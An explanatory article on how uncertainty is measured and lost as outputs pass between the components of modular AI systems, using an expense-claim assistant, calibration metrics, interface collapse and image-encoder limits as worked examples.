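# Uncertainty in modular AI systems: which component's ignorance it reflects

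## Modular AI systems and the measures of their uncertainty

A modular AI system combines separately trained or built parts and passes the output of one part to the next. AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) uses the term *compound AI system* for a system with "multiple interacting components", such as several calls to models, retrievers or external tools. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) use the same term for modular architectures that integrate a large language model with specialized external parts. In many of these systems, the last part is a language model, which writes the answer from the other parts' outputs and, on request, gives a confidence estimate. The answer depends on every part, but the estimate comes only from the language model, so it may not account for errors in the other parts.

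Each separately trained or built part of a modular AI system is a *component*. Components earlier in the chain are *upstream* and later ones are *downstream*. A component passes the next one an *artifact*, which may be a text, a number, a set of documents or a list of vectors. The *interface* is the agreed form of the artifact, and it determines what other information can be passed with it. For example, if the interface allows only a single number, a component cannot also report that the number was hard to read.

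### Three common arrangements

The first arrangement lets a language model answer questions about pictures. An *image encoder*, a neural network that developers usually train beforehand on pictures and their captions, divides the image into small patches and computes vectors (lists of numbers) that describe the patches. A *connector*, often a network with only a few layers, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the words of the question as one sequence.

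A *retriever* searches a collection of documents and passes on those that best match a query. The simplest systems search once and paste the results into the prompt. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) describes this as adding a context c to the query q that the model receives. Newer systems search repeatedly, and the language model writes a new query after each round of reading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) identifies two sources of uncertainty in this loop: the retriever may return irrelevant documents, and the language model may drift from the user's question and write queries that find nothing useful.

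In the third arrangement the language model calls a *tool*, such as a calculator, a database or a currency service. The model writes the tool's name and the arguments, and ordinary software runs the call and returns the result as text. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that each call involves deciding whether to use a tool, which one, and with what arguments. A plausible but wrong argument can produce a result that looks valid. A *silent error* is an upstream error that arrives as well-formed output with no error message.

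### An expense claim

An expense-claim assistant is one example of a modular AI system. When an employee photographs a restaurant bill from Zurich, a receipt reader extracts the amount, a retriever fetches the company's meal policy, a currency tool converts francs into dollars, and a language model decides whether to pay.

Suppose a dinner bill is for 86 francs, the policy allows 60 dollars for a dinner, and a franc is worth 1.25 dollars. The bill comes to 107.50 dollars, so the assistant should reject the claim. But a fold in the paper makes the 8 look like a 3, so the reader passes on "36.00 CHF". The tool correctly converts this to 45 dollars, the retriever finds the right limit, and the language model approves the claim with 95% confidence. That figure is a sensible measure of confidence that 45 is less than 60, but a poor measure of confidence that the company should pay.

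The other components can fail too. The retriever might fetch last year's policy, the tool might return an old exchange rate, and the language model might overlook a rule about alcohol. A variant of the assistant has no separate reader, and its language model receives the photograph through an image encoder and a connector.

### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer r to an input x is the product of these values:

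P(r | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | r₁, x) × … × P(r_N | r₁ … r_N₋₁, x)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.35. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, which is 0.9 here, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). Lin and colleagues caution that this kind of correction reduces the length bias but does not remove it.

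*Entropy* measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For options with probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and about 0.69 when two options share it equally. Researchers compute it over the next token or over whole answers. For whole answers, they sample B answers and average −ln P(r | x) across them, which gives *predictive entropy*.

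Both versions treat "Approve" and "Yes, pay it" as different answers, though they mean the same. *Semantic entropy* corrects for this. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), the method samples several answers and groups two together only if a separate language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. It then sums the probabilities within each group, rescales the totals to sum to one, and computes their entropy. If eight of ten sampled decisions mean "approve" and two mean "reject", and these shares are used as the group probabilities, the semantic entropy is 0.50.

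*Agreement between samples* is a simpler measure, the share of samples that give the most common answer (here 0.8). Its value depends on what the system reruns. If the system reruns only the language model, all ten samples start from the same misread "36.00 CHF". The 2026 method of Soudani and colleagues changes search queries and reasoning steps partway, so the retriever's output varies as well.

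*Stated confidence* is the probability of being right that the model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Lin and colleagues report that these figures tend to be high, round and overconfident. In a related method, researchers show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of the token "True". This is a form of *internal confidence*, a score that comes from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output tokens, although it looks like stated confidence.

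A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict whether a network's answer is right. It uses the network's hidden states, which are the vectors computed between input and output, instead of the output itself. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions also work for the actions of an agent (a language model that carries out a task over many steps) in long runs with tools.

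| Measure | Raw material | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the tokens in one answer | Token probabilities | One run |
| Predictive entropy | Probabilities of several sampled answers | Token probabilities | Several runs |
| Semantic entropy | Sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Text, usually with token probabilities | Several runs |
| Agreement between samples | Sampled answers | Text | Several runs |
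| Stated confidence | A number or phrase in the output | Text | Little beyond one run |
| Probability of "True" | One token in a follow-up question | Token probabilities | One short extra run |
| Probe | Hidden states, plus labeled examples for training | The model's internals | About one run |

In practice, fewer measures are often available than the table suggests. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, and that repeated sampling requires too much computation over long tasks. That leaves stated confidence, which has the weakest theoretical basis.

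### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a score is from being calibrated. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The *Brier score*, which doesn't use bins, is the average of (c − Y)², where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

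*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

In an example with ten expense claims, the assistant decides seven correctly. Score A is 0.70 for every claim. Score B is 0.95 for the seven right decisions and 0.80 for the three wrong ones.

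| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.275 | 0.194 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims a person should check. Score B is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.9 picks out every mistake. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to pick out mistakes, and it barely separates A from B. ECE also depends on the bins. The table puts 0.80 and 0.95 in different bins, and putting them in one bin would lower B's ECE to 0.205. Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change the ranking of methods.

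Uncertainty scores can be close to chance at predicting whether an agent will succeed. Oh and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken, on a customer-service benchmark with tools and a simulated user. They used token probability, entropy and stated confidence to predict success in two domains, and the twelve AUROC values ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. All three scores covered only the agent's own actions, not the uncertainty in what tools and users returned. This omission may partly explain the weak results, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

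### Ambiguity and lack of knowledge

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is irreducible randomness or ambiguity, and *epistemic* uncertainty is a model's lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin: no amount of training data allows a better forecast of heads than 50%. The division has a standard mathematical form:

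H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

Here y is the answer, x the input and θ the model's parameters. Many versions of the model can be compatible with the same training data. The left side is the entropy of their averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each version (aleatoric), and the second is the disagreement between versions (epistemic). For the coin, every version gives 50%, so the second term is zero. If half the versions give "approve" a probability of 100% and the other half give "reject" 100%, the first term is zero and all the uncertainty is epistemic.

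The formula is hard to apply to a language model because developers deploy a single version. Lin and colleagues note that calculating with only that version sets the second term to zero, so missing knowledge counts as ambiguity. Researchers also disagree about the definitions. In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models with opposite predictions. One school of thought considers the epistemic uncertainty maximal because the two models disagree completely, while another considers it close to zero because only two candidates remain.

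Even with an agreed definition, the division would not show which component lacks the knowledge. The parameters θ belong to one model, and the formula takes x as given. For the language model in the expense assistant, x includes "36.00 CHF". Every version of that model would classify 45 dollars as under the limit, so both terms would be near zero even though the amount was wrong.

The labels also depend on which component or system is being considered. For the receipt reader, the folded digit may be irreducibly ambiguous. A better reader might work it out from the prices of the dishes, so the uncertainty reflects a lack of knowledge, and the assistant as a whole could ask for another photograph. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with tools, where noise in a result is aleatoric when it arrives, but an agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating the query.

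Here it is more useful to divide uncertainty by where in the chain it arises. A component's *own uncertainty* is what would remain if its input were certainly correct. *Propagated uncertainty* is the part of the final answer's uncertainty that comes from doubt about the outputs of upstream components. Oh and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's actions from the observations it receives from tools and users. They also tested a shortcut for estimating the uncertainty of observations, using the probabilities that the agent's language model assigns to incoming messages. For messages from the simulated user, these values differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. The probability that the receiving model assigns to a message is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty of its source.

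### Whose uncertainty a score expresses

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, offer a vocabulary for following a score through a chain. They describe an uncertainty statement by six things:

- the *signal*, which is the score or warning itself;
- the *object of concern*, or what the signal is about;
- the *decision role*, such as diagnosis, control of the next step, or communication;
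- the *reuse locus*, the place where the signal becomes available for use;
- the *attribution*, or whose uncertainty people or software take the signal to express;
- the *consumer*, who acts on it.

An uncertainty signal need not be attributed to the component that computed it. Xia and colleagues give the example of an assistant answering a question about buying a laptop for a contractor. The retrieved policy covers employees and has little on contractors. When the surrounding software receives the language model's confidence in its draft, the software becomes the new consumer, but the attribution stays with the model. If the software then warns a person that policy coverage looks incomplete, the attribution moves to the system as a whole. They call it *object drift* when uncertainty about one thing is later mistaken for uncertainty about another. An accountant would make this mistake by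 taking the 95% in the Zurich case as the chance that the company owes the money.

An attribution records how someone interprets a score, and that interpretation can be wrong, so it needs a test. A score *reflects* a component's ignorance if it moves with that component's probability of error while everything else stays fixed. For the receipt reader, one could photograph the same bills with more and more blur and keep the policy, the exchange rate and the question unchanged. Suppose the reader's error rate climbs from 2% to 40%. The final confidence reflects the reader's ignorance if it falls as the error rate rises, but not if it stays at 95%. Xia and colleagues describe a close precedent in which researchers vary one source of input and hold the others fixed to isolate its contribution to the uncertainty.

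Calibration cannot replace this test. Suppose that 80% of receipts are sharp and 2.5% of those are misread, while the other 20% are blurred and 40% of those are misread. Suppose also that every misreading causes a wrong decision and nothing else does. The assistant is then wrong on 10% of claims, so a constant confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated. It still fails the test, because it is the same for sharp and blurred receipts.

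Holding everything else fixed matters as much as varying the blur. Blurred photographs may come mostly from late dinners, where the policy is harder to apply, and that alone could lower confidence. A misread digit can also bring an amount closer to the limit. The folded Zurich bill should therefore be compared with a sharp receipt that really shows 36 francs. If both reach the language model as "36.00 CHF" and the rest of the prompt is the same, the model's input is identical, so no score computed from that input can distinguish the two receipts. This is known as *interface collapse*.

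## What a model can know about an upstream error it cannot see

The folded bill for 86 francs and the sharp receipt for 36 francs illustrate a general argument with three premises:

1. A downstream model computes its answer and its confidence from its input and its weights.
2. The interface passes on the artifact without the upstream component's doubt about it.
3. An upstream component that is sure of its output and one that is almost evenly split between two options can produce the same artifact.

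The downstream model's confidence is therefore the same for both receipts. A model that samples its words may give a different figure on each run, but the sampling doesn't depend on the fold in the paper, so the spread of figures is also the same.

The language model's confidence could be high for both receipts or low for both, but it cannot be low for only the folded one.

### Interface collapse and confidence laundering

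Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, put the argument in mathematical form. They describe the upstream component's state as a probability distribution π over the artifacts it might produce. The interface is a function Φ that turns this distribution into a single artifact, y* = Φ(π), for example by choosing the most probable one. Interface collapse occurs when two different states produce the same artifact:

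π₁ ≠ π₂ and Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂)

In the paper's example, an agent chooses between three search queries. In one state it assigns them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 (π₁), and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 (π₂). The search tool receives the first query either way, so any score g based on the query alone is the same for both states. Formally, g(Φ(π₁)) = g(Φ(π₂)), where Φ maps the agent's probabilities to the query it sends.

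Shi and colleagues use the entropy of π as a simple measure of what the interface removes. The first state has an entropy of 0.23 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and the second has 1.10, almost the maximum for three options.

This measure would also count swapping the 0.03 and the 0.02 as a different state, although the agent would be no less sure. And three nearly tied queries may be three good wordings of the same search, in which case the tie is a poor indicator of the risk of error. Collapse does harm when the merged states differ in how often they lead to errors. Also, π is only the component's own estimate, so a receipt reader can be 95% sure of a 3 when the printed digit is an 8.

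Shi and colleagues call the effect on the next component *confidence laundering*. A fragile decision arrives as well-formed output, which makes it easier to trust too much. For example, a complete tool call looks ready to run, and a filled-in field looks as if someone had checked it. Collapse is a property of the interface, but laundering also depends on how the downstream model responds. If the language model treated every amount from the reader with caution, the collapse would still occur, but there would be less laundering.

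### The data-processing inequality

A theorem from information theory extends the argument from two states to any number. The *mutual information* I(T; A) is the average reduction in uncertainty about T from learning A. Let T be the true amount on the bill, U the reader's internal state, A the artifact and S the language model's confidence. If each depends only on the one before it, they form a chain T → U → A → S, and the *data-processing inequality* holds:

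I(T; S) ≤ I(T; A) ≤ I(T; U)

Each step can preserve or lose information about the true amount but cannot add any. The same limit applies to whether the artifact is right, because S depends only on A.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between language-model agents. An agent with the full context could write the same message that a second agent would receive and answer from it in the same way, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the second agent's. This comparison assumes that each agent makes the best possible use of its input. Tran and Kiela add that real models use long contexts imperfectly, so a well-made message can be more useful than the full context.

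A larger model has the same limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y), where X is the model's input, Y the correct output and H(Y) its entropy. The ceiling is the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input can resolve. No model can exceed it, whatever its size, design or training data, because the model's internal state depends on the input and not on the hidden context. Extra context raises the ceiling if the missing facts exist somewhere. For the expense assistant, they are in the photograph, so passing on more of it could help where a stronger language model could not.

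All of this assumes the model has no other source of information about the amount. If it also receives other inputs O, such as the employee's note or the prices of the dishes, the limit on I(T; S) becomes I(T; A, O), which can be much higher. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) describes such a case in graph neural networks, where each node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbors' vectors. A node can lose information in one layer and recover it in a later one from neighbors that kept it.

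*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes tasks in which the loss can be calculated exactly. In one example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. If the agents exchange only these probabilities, the full ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the match remains, but exchanging the connector types removes it. An accurate confidence figure can therefore leave out information that the next component needs.

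In a related task with nine settings, Chu and Shen compared the calculated loss with the drop in performance when agents passed on probabilities instead of evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two differed by at most 0.020 nats. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B deviated more because it also misestimated probabilities and misread evidence.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a model can fall short of it. Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 entries and asked about one of them. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 when they allowed it to reason for longer. Because the table was complete, the three errors came from poor use of the message. When a model's confidence ignores an upstream error, the message may lack the necessary information or the model may be using it poorly. Only missing information is beyond the model's power to fix.

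### What the missing doubt costs

An example with a single digit shows how much a language model could gain from knowing the reader's uncertainty. Suppose the reader outputs "7" equally often on clear and smudged print, and is right 99% of the time on clear print and 60% of the time on smudged print. The language model receives only the "7" and must estimate the probability that it is correct.

Averaged over both kinds, the reader is right 79.5% of the time. A model that receives only the artifact can do no better than give a confidence of 0.795 in every case. The table compares this model with one that treats the digit as certain and one that also receives the reader's score.

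| What the language model does | Confidence on clear print | Confidence on smudged print | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the digit as certain | 1 | 1 | 0.205 | 0.5 |
| Uses the average error rate | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.163 | 0.5 |
| Receives the reader's score | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.80 |

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a formula that explains the differences between the Brier scores:

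E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

S is the model's confidence and Y is 1 or 0, as in the Brier score. C is the fraction of digits with that confidence that are right. Q is the probability of being right given all the available evidence, which here means the kind of print. For the model that treats the digit as certain, the three terms are 0.042, 0.038 and 0.125, which add up to 0.205.

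The 0.042 measures miscalibration, the gap between a confidence of 1 and the true average of 0.795. Developers can remove it by lowering the model's confidence on every "7", without learning anything about individual receipts. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that adjusting scores in this way after training can reduce only this term.

The 0.038 is the loss from not knowing which kind of print the digit came from. *Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term *grouping loss* for the loss that arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. Recalibration cannot reduce it, since 0.795 is already perfectly calibrated. To reduce it, the model has to receive information about the kind of print or find it elsewhere.

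The remaining 0.125 comes from errors that even the reader's score does not identify. A score of 0.60 marks a digit as doubtful but does not show whether it is wrong, though a better reader or a second photograph might.

Even 0.038 matters when someone has to choose which receipts to check. Of 1,000 sevens, 205 are wrong, and 200 of those come from smudged print. A person with time to check 500 receipts would find 200 of the errors by using the reader's score to choose them. If the confidence were constant, the person could only pick receipts at random and would find about 100.

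The uncertainty about whether the digit is right is 0.507 nats without the reader's score and 0.365 nats with it. The difference of 0.143 nats is the mutual information between the kind of print and whether the digit is right. The interface discards the score, which would resolve about 28% of the uncertainty.

### Implausible values and conflicting inputs

An upstream component's output often contains some evidence of whether it is correct. If the upstream reader had passed on "3600.00 CHF" for a dinner, the language model could have detected the error without a confidence score from the reader. The model can detect individual errors this way because its confidence falls for the wrong value and not for ordinary ones, but only when the error produces an unusual value.

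In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), researchers inserted false figures into a chain of language-model agents. The models caught 71–98% of the altered percentages, since a large shift in a percentage often looks wrong. They caught only 49–86% of the altered dollar amounts. A 12.8% change in a large company's accounts is well within the plausible range, and the models had no correct figure to compare it with.

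*ClashEval* (2024), an older study of retrieval, found a similar pattern. Models were less likely to adopt a false value from a document the further that value was from the truth. Even so, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, replaced its own correct answer with the document's false one more than 60% of the time.

A plausibility check detects unusual values, whether or not they are wrong. It flags a genuine bill for a very expensive dinner but misses the error when the folded bill for 86 francs is read as 36, because 36 francs is an ordinary price. In some fields, such as invoice numbers, one value is about as plausible as another, so the language model has little basis for detecting an error. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a benchmark for understanding receipts, reports that a version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained for the task sometimes confused 1 and 7 in invoice numbers.

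Other inputs can reveal errors that the artifact alone does not. If the reader also passes on the dish prices and they add up to 86 francs, they conflict with a total of 36. This check is useful only if the reader obtained the total and the prices separately. *From Recognition to Reasoning* describes models that added up the items when no total was visible and reported the sum as the total. Such a total matches the items unless the addition is wrong, so the match is no evidence that the reader read either correctly. Gemini 3 Pro often invented a plausible invoice number when the receipt showed none, because the output format had a field for one.

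### Learning the average error rate

A language model can learn how often the reader is wrong if it has seen many of the reader's outputs alongside the correct values, either in training or in its prompt.

Recent models can make good use of a partner's track record. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner. At each of three stages, a model chose whether to rely on the partner, check its work or help it, then saw whatever feedback that choice produced. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5–81.5% of scenarios, and often checked the partner's work when it wasn't worthwhile.

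In the "7" example, this kind of learning lowers the model's confidence from 1 to 0.795. It removes the miscalibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.5, because right and wrong sevens still get the same confidence. A model can learn more specific error rates, such as a higher rate for sevens than for fours. That improves its ranking of receipts with different digits, but it still cannot tell a correctly read "7" from a misread one. A learned error rate helps detect individual errors only if something in the input differs between the right readings and the wrong ones.

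Averages also go out of date. Suppose the share of smudged sevens rises from 50% to 80%, perhaps because the company changed its scanning app. The reader is now right 67.8% of the time, but the language model still sees only sevens and continues to give 79.5%. The reader's scores of 0.99 and 0.60 would remain correct. The model needs feedback to update its average, but an expense system may get none when it wrongly pays a claim and nobody complains.

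### Traces of quality in vectors

The third premise is weaker when components exchange vectors. In the variant of the assistant without a separate reader, a sharp photograph and a smudged one will rarely produce exactly the same vectors, though an encoder can map some different pictures to nearly identical vectors. A trace of the smudge in the vectors could serve the same purpose as the reader's score and recover some or all of the 0.038.

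An image encoder's vectors can retain traces of how the image was processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) tested whether a simple linear classifier could identify the processing from these vectors. For some encoders trained on images paired with text, the classifier identified JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. Encoders trained on images alone generally kept less of this information.

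Whether a trace of the error survives in an encoder's output depends on how the encoder was trained. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) used the length of an encoder's output vector to detect images unlike those it was trained on. The AUROC was 0.99 for pictures reduced to coarse blocks and 0.80–0.95 for galaxies, chest X-rays and retina scans. The method missed mild blur and small changes in contrast because the encoder had been trained on altered copies of each image to ignore such differences. A receipt blurred just enough to make one digit unclear is similar to the images this method misses.

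A trace also doesn't help if the language model doesn't use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) studied language models that receive speech as vectors instead of a transcript. Simple classifiers and regressions could recover the loudness and, less accurately, the pitch of the voice from the last layers of two models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. But removing this information from Ultravox lowered its accuracy in recognizing emotions by only 3.1 percentage points and sarcasm by only 4.0.

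The result for Qwen2-Audio is harder to interpret. Its accuracy on emotions fell by 18 points, but it fell further when Billa removed a larger set of random directions from the vectors, so the drop may reflect general damage. Both models are small and loudness is not a measure of recording quality, so the study shows only that a model can receive information and make little use of it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) suggests a similar limitation in models that solve mathematics problems with tools. They appeared to register whether a tool's result was trustworthy but had no mechanism for using this information in their reasoning.

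### Joint training

Developers can also train the upstream and downstream components together, so that errors in the final answer change both. This can make the second premise false, because the encoder may learn to pass on its uncertainty along with the content. Even a text field can carry this uncertainty if its format is loose. For example, a reader could learn to write "36.00" when its confidence is high and "36" when it is low.

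Whether the encoder passes on its uncertainty depends on what the training rewards. If it rewards only correct decisions, a model that must approve or reject will often make the same choice with or without that information, so training does little to make the encoder pass it on. If the training also penalizes misplaced confidence, the information is useful in every case. Billa attributes the speech models' failure to use tone to their training objectives, not their architecture. One proposed remedy, which Billa did not test, is to train on pairs of recordings with the same words but a different tone. The expense assistant's equivalent would be pairs of receipts for the same amount, one clear and one smudged.

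Joint training can therefore restore the detection of individual errors only if it changes what passes through the interface. If the interface still carries only a number in a fixed format, joint training can make the reader more accurate and give the language model a better estimate of the reader's average error rate, but the language model still cannot distinguish the two receipts that both reach it as "36.00 CHF".

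### Hard cases

Even if the reader passes on its uncertainty, the language model will not catch every plausible wrong value. Suppose the fold hides part of the 8 in such a way that the reader outputs a 3 with 99% confidence. The language model then receives a wrong amount with a high score, which gives it more reason to trust the amount than if it had received no score. Among the 1,000 sevens, five errors are of this kind. The language model cannot detect them from the reader's score, but it might be able to from the prices of the dishes.

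In the opposite case, the reader is unsure but its value is correct. A model that receives the reader's score assigns only 60% confidence to each of the 500 smudged sevens, of which 300 are right. Compared with the model that always gives 0.795 confidence, its Brier score is worse on the 300 correct readings (0.16 against 0.04) but better on the 200 wrong ones (0.36 against 0.63). The total gain on the wrong readings is larger than the total loss on the correct ones, so low confidence in smudged digits is the right policy even though most of them are read correctly, and a single correct answer with low confidence is not evidence of a fault.

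A system can also reach the right answer from a wrong value. If the reader turns 86 francs into 96, the assistant calculates 120 dollars instead of 107.50, and both are over the 60-dollar limit. The assistant can therefore be highly confident in rejecting the claim even if it is unsure of the amount. That uncertainty would matter if another component added the amount to the employee's yearly total. To judge whether the uncertainty affects a decision, the language model needs the reader's alternative readings as well as its confidence score. If the reader is 60% sure of "86", the rejection is safe if the alternative is 96, but not if it is 36, because 36 francs is only 45 dollars.

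Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the reader passes on 36 francs, or 45 dollars, and the retriever fetches an old policy with a limit of 40 dollars. The assistant correctly rejects the claim, but for the wrong reasons. An evaluation that checks only final decisions counts this as a success. If developers train a confidence score on such results, it will assign high confidence to a combination of components that both failed.

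### Inheriting doubt and estimating it again

Shi and colleagues distinguish two ways a downstream model can become uncertain about an artifact. It *inherits* uncertainty when it receives some record of the upstream component's uncertainty, such as "36.00, 52%; 86.00, 48%". It *re-estimates* the risk of error when it receives only "36.00" and infers that the value may be wrong because it is a low price for a three-course dinner. They use the word *propagation* only for the first. Re-estimation can be useful, but it starts from the artifact, so it cannot recover the near-tie between 36.00 and 86.00.

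Re-estimating works worst for silent errors. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found that agents treated plausible values from failing tools as solid evidence for their next calls, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that failures without an error message were the hardest to detect. Xia and colleagues point out that people who review the system's output cannot restore a signal lost between two components. Reviewers can return to the original photograph if the system kept it, but that means collecting the evidence again.

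The two methods catch different errors. Inherited doubt flags a plausible amount that the reader gave a low score, while a fresh estimate can flag an absurd amount that the reader gave a high score. A system that uses both must not count the same evidence twice. If the reader has already lowered its score because 36 francs is cheap for a dinner, the language model should not lower its confidence again for the same reason. Chu and Shen's method for combining agents' probabilities corrects for this kind of shared information.

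The model also has to act sensibly on the uncertainty it is told about. In some of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of the partner's possible states, so the models did not have to infer them from the track record. This prevented some errors but caused new ones.

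## Image encoders: detail lost and detail ignored

In the variant of the expense assistant without a separate reader, the language model receives the photograph as vectors, and it can still misread 86 francs as 36. The encoder or the connector may drop the detail that distinguishes an 8 from a 3, or the detail may reach the language model but have no effect on its answer. The wrong amount looks the same in both cases, but a different component is at fault, and the language model had the information it needed to avoid the error only in the second.

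### From pixels to the language model

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use as a test case, processes a picture in five steps:

1. Software resizes the picture to 336 × 336 pixels.
2. The encoder cuts it into 24 × 24 = 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and adds its position.
3. The encoder's layers update every patch vector using all the others, and produce 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
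4. The connector, a network with two layers, converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length the language model uses for a word.
5. The language model places these vectors before the words of the question and processes the whole sequence.

In the last step, each position can draw only on earlier positions. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that, because the image comes before the words, the words can draw on the image vectors, but the image vectors are the same whatever the question is.

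Detail can disappear at every step. If the original photograph is 3,000 pixels wide and a digit is 36 pixels tall, resizing leaves the digit about 4 pixels tall, and no encoder can restore the lost detail. The encoder keeps mainly what its training rewarded. Some connectors also shorten the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighboring patches into one, which reduces 576 vectors to 144, and Idefics2 condenses the 576 into 64. Later layers of the language model can then lose detail that earlier layers contained.

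### Image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically

LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so this training does little to make the encoder record it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of different pictures that CLIP encodes as similar vectors. They compared vectors by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

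"Eyes Wide Shut?" tests models on 150 pairs of images that CLIP encodes as similar despite visible differences. It asks 300 simple questions about them, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and a model scores on a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above the 25% of pairs expected from guessing.

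The extreme case has a simple limit. Suppose two images are equally common, have opposite answers and produce identical vectors. A language model that answers "left" with probability p for one must do so for the other, so its average accuracy is

(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

If an image encoder gives two images the same embedding, and a yes/no question has a different correct answer for each, no downstream model can do better than chance across the pair. A model that answers "yes" with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of getting both right, which is at most 25%, and zero if it always gives the same answer. The only calibrated confidence for either answer is 50%.

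Calibration can again hide the lost detail if some images with the same vectors are more common than others. Suppose nine of ten receipts with the same vectors show a 3 and the tenth shows an 8. A model that always answers 3 with 90% confidence is calibrated but misreads every 8.

CLIP's vectors for these pairs are similar but not identical. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart, and a small network can learn to use a difference of that size if it is consistent. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) notes that two images with opposite labels may share enough other concepts to justify a high similarity, as two photographs of the same dog would.

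The test also differs from the system in that CLIP compares pictures using one summary vector per image, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes on the 576 patch vectors. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that the patch vectors contain detail that CLIP's comparison misses. On pairs of pictures that differ only in whether an object is to the left or right of another, CLIP matched 1.9% of pairs to the right captions, while LLaVA-1.5, using the same encoder with the same weights, matched 93.2%. When they trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the summary vector, it matched 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a comparable version that received the patch vectors.

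The advantage was smaller on the pairs that Tong and colleagues had collected. In a version of that test with captions, CLIP scored 14.0%, LLaVA-1.5 36.0% and the newer LLaMA-3-V-8B 50.0%. Guessing would score 25%. So the patches contained some of the information missing from the summary vector, but the models still failed on at least half of the pairs. Accuracy alone cannot show how many of those failures come from the encoder.

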